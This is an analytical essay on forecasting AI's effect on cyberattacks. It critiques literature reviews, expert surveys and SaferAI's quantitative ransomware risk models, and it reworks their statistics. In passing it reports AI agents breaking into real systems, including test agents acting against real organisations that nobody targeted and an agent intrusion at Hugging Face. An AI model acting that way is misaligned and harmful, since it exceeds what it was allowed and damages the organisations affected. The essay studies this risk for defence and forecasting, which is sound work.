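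Some of the review's most striking numbers come from companies that sell security products. The figure of a 135% rise in social engineering after ChatGPT became popular comes from Darktrace's announcement of an upgrade to its email security product. CrowdStrike reported a 110% rise in attacks on cloud services and a 75% rise in intrusions. These percentages measure total growth in the cases each company saw and do not isolate the part that AI caused. They also have no starting number, so a 135% rise could mean an increase from 20 attacks to 47 or from 20,000 to 47,000.

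The grades have a similar problem because they are ordinal, so they rank the steps without measuring the distance between them. Large-scale use could be ten times more than early use or a thousand times more. A grade also doesn't show how much a step matters. Attacks on people have the highest grade, but TechInformed reports that in the security company Mandiant's 2024 investigations, attackers got in through exploits 33% of the time and through phishing 14% of the time. Because attacks on people already have the top grade, the scale could not show an increase even if these attacks doubled every year.

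A forecaster therefore can't draw a trend line through grades or multiply them by a cost. Dates are more useful. If a reviewer notes when researchers first demonstrated each technique and when the first real case appeared, the gaps show roughly how long new techniques take to reach attackers. Undetected cases would make the gaps look too long, while leaving out techniques with no real case so far would make them look too short.

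Publication also takes time, so reviews lag behind the newest models. Potter and colleagues ended their search in August 2025, 16 months before December 2026. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete would grow about tenfold over those 16 months. Many of the papers were already out of date when the reviewers read them, because they had tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, stated that AI could not yet carry out whole attacks by itself. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network, though the network had no defenders.

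### Different rules, different verdicts

A review's inclusion rules can largely determine what it finds. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* accepted only papers that use or develop an agent built on a language model for security work. They had to be in English, at least four pages long and published between January 2023 and March 2026. Criminals don't publish papers like these, and a company's report on criminals would rarely qualify. If someone used this collection to grade attack steps on the four-level scale, few steps would be graded above "research only", however much AI real attackers were using.

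*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) covers only papers that apply language models to the work of teams who monitor networks for attacks, so its evidence is mainly about defence. The reviewers also screened papers for novelty, which might well have excluded studies that repeated an earlier experiment and found no benefit, even though forecasters need such studies.

The International AI Safety Report draws on research, company reports and government assessments, as Potter and colleagues do, but it addresses the harder question of how far AI has contributed to trends in attacks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. For each type of threat, Bengio and colleagues list the trend, the evidence that attackers use AI, and AI's probable contribution. Attackers stole more data and passwords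 between 2024 and 2025, and one source reported a 92.7% rise in data taken by ten major ransomware families. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judge AI's contribution to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. Potter and colleagues gave their highest grade to the attack step that includes data theft.

These two verdicts are compatible, because AI can be used in many attacks without having caused much of the increase. The difference in scope also affects the reviews' overall conclusions. Bengio and colleagues consider AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but they place these outside their cyber section and include them only for comparison. They conclude that it remains uncertain whether AI has increased the scale and severity of cyberattacks. Potter and colleagues include attacks on people, where the evidence of widespread AI use is strongest,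 so their review can leave a reader more alarmed.

The Safety Report's approach is better for assessing marginal risk because it separates whether AI was used in an attack from whether AI caused it. The approach still depends on judgement, because better detection can produce the same rise in reported attacks as better attackers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that incident reports rarely provide enough evidence to choose confidently between such explanations.

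### Making reviews more reliable

A living review is one that reviewers keep updating as new evidence appears, on a fixed schedule or after major events. Potter and colleagues plan to update theirs continuously. The Safety Report team has published interim "Key Updates", and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field had outpaced a single yearly report.

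Language models could make frequent updates less work by screening new papers. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) measured how often different models agreed with one another. Agreement averaged 0.87 on reasons to exclude a paper and 0.78 on reasons to include one, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was highest on simple, objective rules, such as whether a paper is in English. Models can all agree and still be wrong, so reviewers would need to compare a sample of their decisions with human ones. It might be sensible to have models remove clearly irrelevant papers and people grade the rest.

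Grades are much easier to update if reviewers keep a dated table of the evidence behind each one. This table covers AI use in attacks on systems.

| Evidence | Period | Who reported it | Grade it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on staying on a machine, with no real case found | 2021 to August 2025 | Researchers | Research only |
| Spying campaign against about 30 organisations | Reported in November 2025 | The developer of the AI | Early real-world use, for steps with enough detail |
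| 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity | March 2025 to March 2026 | The same developer | Early real-world use, including staying on a machine |
| Agents under test acting against real organisations | July 2026 | The institute running the test | None, because nobody intended misuse |

The third row would change a grade. Anthropic compared the activity of 832 accounts with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and found that together they had used AI for all 14 of its tactics. Those include persistence (staying on a machine), for which Potter and colleagues had found only research. The accounts are not a representative sample, because Anthropic picked the ones with enough detail to classify. Using AI for a tactic also doesn't mean that the tactic worked. These problems rule out estimating how common each tactic is, but they hardly affect the conclusion that somebody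 has tried using AI for each one.

Reviewers also need dates to avoid averaging results from different models. Studies from 2023 and mid-2024 found that AI-written phishing emails were less effective than human-written ones, but later studies found that fully automated phishing could match human experts. A reviewer who pooled them all would conclude that AI was slightly worse than people at phishing, which may no longer have been true when the review was published.

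Reviewers should also grade their sources by asking who saw the event, what they stand to gain, and whether anybody else checked the account. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) grades its sources in an evidence table. The reviewers marked one Chinese-language paper as having insufficient detail because they could not recover enough of its text, and did not use it as primary evidence. Scoring a review's own procedure does not replace grading its sources. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) usefully combines a database search with a manual search of incident databases and white papers. It gives itself 4.5 points out of 5, but some of those points are for steps such as defining inclusion rules, which a review can complete while still relying on unreliable sources.

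To grade a claim, a reviewer has to trace it to its origin, because several reports may repeat a single observation. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mention in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that some results from the 832 accounts also appear in the 2026 data breach report by Verizon, a telecoms company. A reviewer who treated Verizon and Anthropic as independent sources would count those results twice. In its 2025 report, Verizon likewise cited the AI companies as the source of its evidence that attackers were using generative AI.

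Tracing claims also catches mistakes. The Safety Report's summary says one AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a contest with over 400 mostly human teams. Its main text links the 77% to the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran between AI systems. TechInformed reports that the competing systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, in the final. No whole number of flaws out of 63 rounds to 77%, so that figure probably comes from earlier results, and the 400 teams probably come from a different contest.

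Finally, reviewers can register their protocol by publishing the question, search terms, inclusion rules and coding scheme before they look at the evidence. This prevents them from moving the line between "early" and "large-scale" use after seeing how it affects the result. For example, the protocol could require reports of at least five unconnected groups from at least two independent sources before use counts as large-scale. The exact numbers would be arbitrary, but two coders could apply them to the spying campaign and get the same grade. Because the field is so new, reviewers will also meet cases that nobody planned for, such as AISI's runaway agents, so they need to be able to amend the protocol, with a date and a reason for each change.

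## Surveying experts

Surveys can collect evidence that experts have but haven't published. An investigator who has spent the year responding to ransomware attacks may know which steps AI helps the attackers with, even if her contracts stop her from publishing it. Researchers who run such a survey have to decide who counts as an expert, how to recruit them, what to ask, what scale to use and how to summarise the answers, and each choice can change the result.

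The survey by Potter and colleagues is a good one to examine in detail because they published the questions, the number of answers to each and the spread of the main scores. Readers can therefore redo much of the arithmetic.

### Who counts as an expert

Ideally, respondents would know both what AI systems can do and how attackers and defenders work in practice, but few people know both well. Potter and colleagues sought researchers and practitioners in AI and security. Of the 47 respondents who rated their familiarity with language models and AI agents, 33 called themselves experts or very familiar, and one was not familiar at all. Their security experience varied more. Of the 43 who reported it, 14 had more than ten years and 22 had three years or less, including nine with less than one.

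The group therefore probably understood AI better than security. This gap matters most for questions about ordinary organisations. Whether a dental practice installs a patch, for example, depends on its billing system and its IT contractor, and a machine learning researcher may never have had to think about either. Newcomers' answers aren't necessarily less accurate, but it would help to see the average for the 14 veterans alongside the overall average.

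Answers can also vary with the respondent's job. SANS, a company that trains security professionals, asked security leaders and practitioners the same question about formal programmes for managing AI risk. Half of the leaders reported having one, compared with 36% of the practitioners. SANS treats the gap as a real difference in perception, but it could also be partly a difference between employers, because the two groups did not necessarily work for the same organisations. In either case, the result of a survey that mixed the two groups would depend on how many of each responded.

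### Recruitment and non-response

Nobody has a complete list of experts on AI and cybersecurity, so researchers can't sample them at random. Potter et al. used snowball sampling, emailing colleagues in universities and companies and asking them to pass the survey on. This method takes few resources and reaches people who would ignore a stranger's email. But it leaves no record of how many people received the survey, and people tend to forward things to colleagues with similar views of the field.

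Only 34 of the 129 people who opened the survey finished it. Each question received between 17 and 46 answers, partly because some questions went to only a random selection of respondents. People who didn't finish may have had different views from those who did. For example, someone who thinks the AI threat is overblown has less reason to spend time on a long questionnaire about it. One could partly check for this by comparing the early answers of the dozen or so people who stopped partway with those of the 34 who finished.

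### Ratings of AI's present help

The experts first rated how effective AI is today on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means slightly effective and 3 means moderately effective.

| AI's present help with | Mean | Standard deviation | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on systems | 3.2 | 1.0 | 46 |
| Attacks on people | 3.7 | 1.0 | 44 |
| Defence of systems | 2.7 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Defence of people | 2.4 | 0.9 | 45 |

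Respondents thought AI helped attackers more than defenders, especially when the target was a person. For systems, the gap of 0.5 has a p-value of 0.017, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if the true averages were equal. The published p-value matches a test that treats the attack and defence ratings as coming from different people, although most respondents must have given both. Comparing each person's two ratings would be a better test and would probably give stronger evidence of a gap, since someone impressed by AI is likely to rate it highly for both attack and defence.

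The wording of the questions is a bigger worry. The attack question is about how effective AI is in "accelerating attacks", while the defence question is about "helping build defenses". A tool that checks the dental practice's alerts twice as fast speeds up defence without building anything. Some of the gap may come from this difference in wording, but the survey results aren't enough to tell how much.

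Potter and colleagues also asked how much each step would benefit from AI.

| Group | Highest rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on systems | Reconnaissance (4.2) | Access and remote control (3.0) |
| Attacks on people | Impersonation (4.5) | Delivering malicious content (3.7) |
| Defence of systems | Detecting attacks (3.8) | Deploying fixes (3.1) |

They discuss these ratings under the heading of AI's current impact, but they asked respondents about benefits "in the near future (3-5 years)". Even the lowest-rated defence step scores 3.1, while defence as a whole scores 2.7. It would be strange for respondents to think AI helps with every step of defence more than it helps with defence overall. The scores would make more sense if the step ratings are about 2030 and the overall rating is about the present.

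Each step rating also rests on only 20 to 30 answers. Detecting attacks beats deploying fixes by 0.7, and the standard error of that gap, treating the answers as independent, is:

√(0.9² / 24 + 1.1² / 30) = 0.27

The gap is about 2.6 standard errors. This is weaker evidence than it would be if there were only two steps, because five steps make ten pairs, and comparing the highest with the lowest after seeing the results selects the largest gap. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment for this, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The p-value would then have to be below 0.5%, and it is about 1.3%. So the survey is only weak evidence that deploying fixes will benefit least, though the literature review supports the same conclusion. The gap between reconnaissance and remote control is much larger and easily passes the same kind of test.

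### Expected dates for automation

Potter and colleagues asked respondents when AI could do each of 23 activities without human help, apart from being given the necessary inputs. For activities that involved attacking or defending systems, they asked respondents to imagine a network with a web server, a database, internal users and a server that manages accounts. The options were already, in the next two years, in 3–5 years, in 6–10 years, in more than ten years, and never. The researchers numbered the options from 1 to 6 and averaged the responses.

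| Activities | Mean | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attacks on systems | 2.3 | Phishing from inside the network (1.4) | Working out how complex software works without its source code (2.7) |
| 3 attacks on people | 2.0 | Deepfake fraud and email impersonation (1.7 each) | Copying someone's gait or typing pattern (2.6) |
| 9 defences of systems | 2.8 | Blocking phishing messages (1.7) | Finding the root cause of every vulnerability (3.4) |
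| 3 defences of people | 2.5 | Stopping email impersonation (2.2) | Spotting copied gaits or typing patterns (2.8) |

The numbers being averaged are labels for ordered categories, so an average of 2.3 does not mean slightly more than two years away, as Potter and colleagues read it. Suppose that six out of ten people choose "in the next two years" and four choose "in 3–5 years". The average is 2.4. It is also 2.4 if nine choose "in the next two years" and one chooses "never", although everybody in the first group expects the activity within five years and one person in the second expects it never to happen. Averaging also counts the step from "more than ten years" to "never" as equal to the step from "already" to "in the next two years".

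Reporting the share of respondents who expect each activity by each date would be clearer. In the example, that share is 100% within five years for the first group and 90% for the second. A median also works if fewer than half of respondents choose "never".

The survey's lowest p-value for systems, below 0.001, is for the finding that respondents gave later dates for defences than for attacks. The published test result is close to what one gets by treating the 172 answers about attacks and the 192 about defences as coming from 364 different people, but only a few dozen people gave them. Someone who expects fast progress will tend to give early dates throughout, so these answers contain much less information than answers from 364 separate people would.

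The defence tasks are also harder. An AI system meets the standard for attack if it can find flaws in one network, build an exploit from them and take the data. To meet the standard for defence, it has to find the root causes of *all* vulnerabilities, or detect zero-days while rarely missing one or raising a false alarm. Defence really is difficult in this way, since one unfixed flaw can be enough for a criminal. But the researchers chose how demanding to make each task, and experts would presumably have given earlier dates for easier defence tasks.

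### The balance score

The most quoted result comes from a question about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. Thirty-five people answered, scoring each of three periods from 0 (only attackers benefit) to 100 (only defenders benefit), with 50 meaning that both sides benefit equally.

| Period | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Distance towards attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
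| Next 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 to 42.9 | 31.6% |
| Next 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 | 36.3 to 50.9 | 12.8% |
| Next 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 | 40.9 to 58.7 | 0.4% |

The last column is the distance from parity as a share of the largest possible distance. For two years it is:

(50 − 34.2) / 50 = 31.6%

Potter and colleagues report that the balance favours attackers by 31.7%, a figure probably calculated from the unrounded mean. It does not mean 31.7% more attacks, or attacks that succeed 31.7% more often, though a reader could easily take it that way. Because the scale has no units, the same answer can correctly be expressed as a very different percentage. If the score is read as defenders' share of the total benefit, defenders get 34.2 points and attackers 65.8, so attackers will gain 92% more than defenders.

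The intervals come from the standard deviations and the number of answers. For the two-year score:

34.2 ± 2.03 × 25.3 / √35 = 34.2 ± 8.7

Respondents on average expected attackers to gain more than defenders over two years. The five-year and ten-year scores are compatible with parity, since their intervals include 50. The score rises by 15.6 points between two and ten years. If people's answers for those two dates were unrelated, the interval for this rise would be about 3 to 28 points, so the expected narrowing of the attackers' advantage is probably more than noise, though its size is very uncertain.

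An average close to 50 could also arise without any expert expecting parity. If half of them answered 24 and the other half 76, the mean would be 50 and the standard deviation 26, about the same as the real ten-year figures. Some answers near 50 may mean "I don't know".

These intervals assume that the 35 people are a random sample of experts, which they aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the snowball sampling reached groups of five colleagues and that the correlation between colleagues' answers was 0.2. The variance of the mean would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the two-year interval would widen to between 22.5 and 45.9, which still excludes parity. Non-response could change the result more. Another 94 people opened the survey but did not answer this question. There is no particular reason to think they favoured defenders, but if their average score would have been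 56, a slight lean towards defenders, the average for all 129 people would be 50, which is parity.

The periods are also ambiguous. "Within the next 10 years" could mean the situation in the tenth year or the average over all ten. Under the first reading, the answers of 43.6 for five years and 49.8 for ten mean that the defenders' disadvantage has almost disappeared by the tenth year. Under the second, they imply an average of 56 for years six to ten, so defenders would be ahead for much of that time.

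Later events can't show whether a balance score was right, because nobody has said how to measure either side's benefit. If the two-year score had been 45 instead of 34, a forecaster looking back from 2027 could not tell which was more accurate. The expected dates are also vague, but someone can at least test whether an AI system performs the task.

### A survey of national security practitioners

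*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. IST invited 350 people and offered them $150 to complete the survey, and 111 completed it. Most were current or former US government officials, with a median of ten years in government, and all were based in the United States. Only 42 answered the optional section on cybersecurity.

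| | Potter and colleagues | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Researchers and practitioners in AI and security | US national security practitioners |
| Recruitment | Snowball | Professional networks, then snowball |
| Completed | 34 of 129 who opened it | 111 of 350 invited |
| Answers on the cyber balance | 35 | Up to 42 |
| Result | Mean of 34.2 out of 100 over two years | 57% expect a tilt towards attackers |

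The second survey has a clearer response rate and more experienced respondents, but its cyber result is no more precise. With 42 answers, the 95% interval for the 57% runs from about 42% to 71%, so it is uncertain whether even a majority of such people expect a shift in attackers' favour. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias from how people were chosen, although the foreword describes the sample of more than 100 as large enough to avoid too much bias in either direction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section, where they warn that the sample may over-represent people who see AI as an important policy issue.

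In the same cyber section, 88% of the 42 respondents expected AI to improve defence significantly or transform it. AI could still tilt the balance towards attackers, who may gain even more. Asking only about the size of a benefit, or only about the balance between two benefits, could therefore give opposite impressions of what the same people think.

The two groups also seem to disagree about which step matters most. Reconnaissance had the highest rating in the earlier survey, but only 25% of the practitioners called AI-assisted reconnaissance a critical risk, compared with 52% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. However, the surveys asked different questions. AI could make it far easier to list every dental practice that runs the booking software, but add little danger if a search engine already did that well enough.

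Timing may be another reason. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Mythos 5 during the survey, on 9 June. On 21 July, after the survey closed, OpenAI published its account of an AI agent breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili asked readers to keep these dates in mind, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

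Respondents in early May had therefore seen different evidence from those in July, and no respondent had seen OpenAI's account. The researchers could compare early and late answers, but with the 42 respondents split into two equal groups, the share expecting AI to favour attackers would have to differ by about 30 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Asking the same people again after a major event would detect much smaller changes.

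Even experienced people can get a question's format wrong. In their survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the timing of very advanced AI. Each forecast required three years, by which the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The years should run from earliest to latest, but two respondents gave them in exactly the reverse order, which the researchers corrected. Another 17 gave years in an order that made no sense, so the researchers kept only the middle year. Every respondent also saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

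Survey results can also be misreported. The respondents' median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The web summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), reports this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. This is a different claim, because the median would also be 33% if every respondent had given that probability, and then none of them would have expected it to happen.

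### Larger samples and other designs

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) avoids the problem of small samples. It surveyed 804 people from 92 countries, including senior executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026). Of these respondents, 94% said AI would be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity in the year ahead. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be less than two points, but the answer doesn't show whether they expected the change to be good or bad, or how large they expected it to be.

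The World Economic Forum reports that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The accompanying chart shows whether respondents thought each risk had increased or decreased, so 87% may be the share who thought this risk had grown at all, which is a weaker claim. "AI-related vulnerabilities" could also mean flaws in a company's own AI tools, in which case the answers would have little to do with attackers who use AI to find flaws in other software.

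Company surveys can be even larger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a Darktrace survey in which 96% of more than 1,500 security leaders agreed that AI makes defenders faster. Almost anyone who uses an AI-based security tool could agree with that statement, because it is true if the tool saves some time.

Asking about quantities that will later be measured is more useful for forecasting. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public in successive waves, with new questions in each. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people will report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

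| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These answers are about harm, in dollars, and the FBI's reports will show how close they were. Only one of the two scenarios can happen, however, so nobody will be able to check the 52% difference between them in 2031, which is the part closest to marginal risk. The panel also expected much of the growth to come from deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages. Losses could therefore rise as predicted even if AI made no difference to break-ins like the one at the dental practice. (The two designs are not wholly separate efforts, since two of the four authors of the IST report work at the Forecasting Research Institute.)

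Experts can also write a joint judgement instead of answering a questionnaire. The National Academies did this in 2026 and concluded that AI was likely to give attackers the advantage in the near term but had the potential to improve security in the long term. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that they also called for stronger basic security across society. A joint text can give a more detailed argument than a score can, but it doesn't show how many of the experts had doubts. The National Academies' judgement agrees with both surveys on the short term, but this adds only a little confidence because the experts draw on much the same evidence.

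### Reasons, disagreement and untested steps

The written answers are often more useful than the scores because they suggest what a forecaster should track. In the survey by Potter and colleagues, respondents gave several reasons for expecting attackers to gain more at first. The most common was that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to secure everything. Another was that defenders need reliable tools and will take longer to trust AI with important work. If trust is the main obstacle, the gap should narrow as the tools become more reliable, and a forecaster can track how many organisations let AI install patches without approval. More reliable tools will help less if the main obstacle is that attackers need only one flaw, in which case the number of flaws left in common software is a better measure.

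Those who expected the gap to narrow pointed to defenders' larger budgets and access to more legitimate training data. Others doubted there would be a gap at all. Ten of the 35 respondents (about 29%) expected defenders to benefit more even within two years. One argued that AI could take over "the easier side of security", which is what most attacks target. For example, it could filter phishing messages, install patches for known flaws and correct bad settings.

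Some of the practitioners who answered the IST survey worried that AI would exploit ordinary weaknesses more efficiently, and one thought that the security gap between large companies and small and medium-sized ones would widen. Others hoped that AI would help small defenders keep up. For the dental practice, the disagreement is about whether automated patching will reach an organisation with no security staff. A single balance score can't express the possibility that banks will gain from AI while dental practices lose, so it would be better to ask about the two separately.

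Surveys can also cover the steps that had no benchmark in 2025. Potter and colleagues got 18 answers on when AI could deploy patches by itself and 21 on when it could evade a system's defences. The average answer for evasion was within five years, as it was for every other attack on systems. Experts also have less evidence about steps without benchmarks, so it is more important to choose people with direct experience. Twenty IT contractors who work for small businesses could probably tell us more about how quickly patches will get installed than a hundred AI researchers could.

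## Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

Test scores measure what AI can do, and balance scores record which side experts expect to gain. A quantitative risk model goes further and estimates damage. It splits an attack into quantities that people can estimate separately, such as the number of criminal groups and their success rate, then links each quantity to a benchmark so that a projected score can be converted into a projected loss in dollars.

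SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed attempt for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose representative attack scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are observable quantities, such as benchmark scores, for updating the estimates.
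5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total damage.

### The basic calculation

For one kind of attack in one year, the formula is:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 gangs make 10 attempts each, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The 1,000 attempts then lead to 50 successes and $50 million of damage. The table shows how this estimate changes if experts expect AI to increase all four factors.

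| Factor | Without AI | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 1.2 | 120 |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 1.6 | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | 1.2 | $1.2 million |
| Expected annual harm | $50 million | 3.456 | $172.8 million |

The marginal risk is the difference, $122.8 million. No multiplier is larger than 1.6, but together they more than triple the harm. Errors also compound, so if the experts overestimate every multiplier by 10%, the total is 46% too high.

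Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so the increase can be divided among the factors. The success rate accounts for 38% of the increase (ln 1.6 / ln 3.456), the extra attempts for 33%, and the other two factors for 15% each. A defender could use these shares to decide whether to concentrate on blocking break-ins or on limiting the damage from each one.

### Carrying the ranges through

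Experts are usually unsure of every factor, so they give ranges. Suppose each "with AI" figure in the table is the middle of a range, and the true value has a 90% chance of lying between half and double that figure. Monte Carlo sampling can combine these ranges. A computer randomly picks a value for each factor, with values near the middle more likely, and multiplies the four together. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times, and the middle 90% of the results form the 90% interval for the total.

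If the draws are independent and follow log-normal distributions, which treat halving and doubling as equally likely errors, the interval runs from $43 million to $691 million. Multiplying the four lowest values together, and then the four highest, would give a range of $10.8 million to almost $2.8 billion. That range is much too wide, because four independent estimates are rarely all that far off in the same direction.

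The average of the draws is $246 million, well above the middle value of $172.8 million, because a few very large results pull it up. Expected harm is an average, so a forecaster who multiplies only the middle values will underestimate it.

### A pilot with one step and five puzzles

The link between a benchmark task and a real-world factor is the least certain part of the method. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this link for a single step of a cyberattack. In this step, a cybercrime group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems has to develop and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

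The pilot used five Cybench puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough order of difficulty. For the five chosen, these times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could solve, then estimated the group's chance of success with that system.

The researchers invited 20 experts on AI and cybersecurity, and 11 accepted. Only seven answered for every puzzle, and the researchers excluded responses from two people who had misunderstood the question. The experts met online for two hours in two groups. For each puzzle, they spent seven and a half minutes working alone, five minutes discussing it and two and a half minutes revising their estimates.

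The table shows the revised estimates. The averages are calculated from the published answers of seven people for the two easiest puzzles and five people for the others.

| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

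Murray and colleagues summarise the result as a rise from 25% to 30–35% with the models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench.

The average answer for the hardest puzzle is 58%, but nobody answered between 38% and 70%. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill, so an AI system that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, which an isolated puzzle does not test, and that few criminals know how to use AI effectively.

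Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but not between groups. On the 244-minute puzzle, for example, group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after. With only one group, the pilot would have shown apparent agreement on either 38% or about 72%. Close agreement after a short discussion is therefore weak evidence that a panel is right.

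Vague questions also caused some of the spread. Experts wanted to know how well defended the company was, how much time the gang had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle once or every time. In the later method paper, Murray and colleagues define "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten.

Researchers have put the same kind of question to larger panels in biosecurity. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports answers from 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI had several hypothetical abilities.

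### From one step to nine scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine scenarios, from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a leading state stealing missile designs. The researchers chose realistic and historically common combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in which AI was likely to help, so the scenarios are not a representative sample of all attacks.

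The scenario published in the most detail resembles the dental example, but the victims are larger companies, with 75 to 250 employees. A criminal group of about ten people exploits a flaw in a public web application, copies the victim's data, locks the originals and demands a ransom.

To estimate how many such groups exist, the researchers started with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from its developers. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those get in through exploits. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The percentages come from different reports, several of them by security vendors, and the sources' figures often conflict.

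Based on the staff time needed, the researchers estimated that each group could make at most 150 attempts a year. Working backwards from known successes gave 350, and they settled on 200. They estimated a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running commands and a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges. Multiplying these by the chances for the later steps gives an overall success rate of 6.4%.

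A successful attack costs the victim an average of $165,000 in ransom, because 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is $550,000. Recovery costs another $650,000. The baseline is therefore:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers checked the estimate of criminal income against known ransom payments. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the business earned as much as those in the scenario, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Known payments in 2024 totaled $813 million, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. This supports the estimate, but ransom is only a fifth of the damage in the baseline, and the check doesn't cover the rest.

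Cybersecurity experts reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one person.

### Nine experts and two rounds

Murray and colleagues next estimated how AI changes each factor. For the ransomware scenario, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

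Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 sets of answers. The researchers linked some factors, such as getting into the network, the number of groups and the number of attempts, to BountyBench. They linked others, such as moving through the network and the size of the ransom, to Cybench. Some of these links are weak. For example, the researchers acknowledge that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations. They used Cybench for these because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files.

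For each combination, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then met online to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, rather than to reach a consensus. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) led the discussion. The experts then gave their final estimates separately.

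They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A 60% chance of getting in can rise by at most two thirds, but the number of groups could grow tenfold.

The experts also disagreed on substance. Some doubted that technical skill was the barrier to entering the ransomware business, since one developer, LockBit, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from its affiliates. Others expected newcomers to reuse old published ransomware instead of becoming affiliates. AI could also automate much of the work in an attack, but a gang might not want to attack more often if that made arrest more likely.

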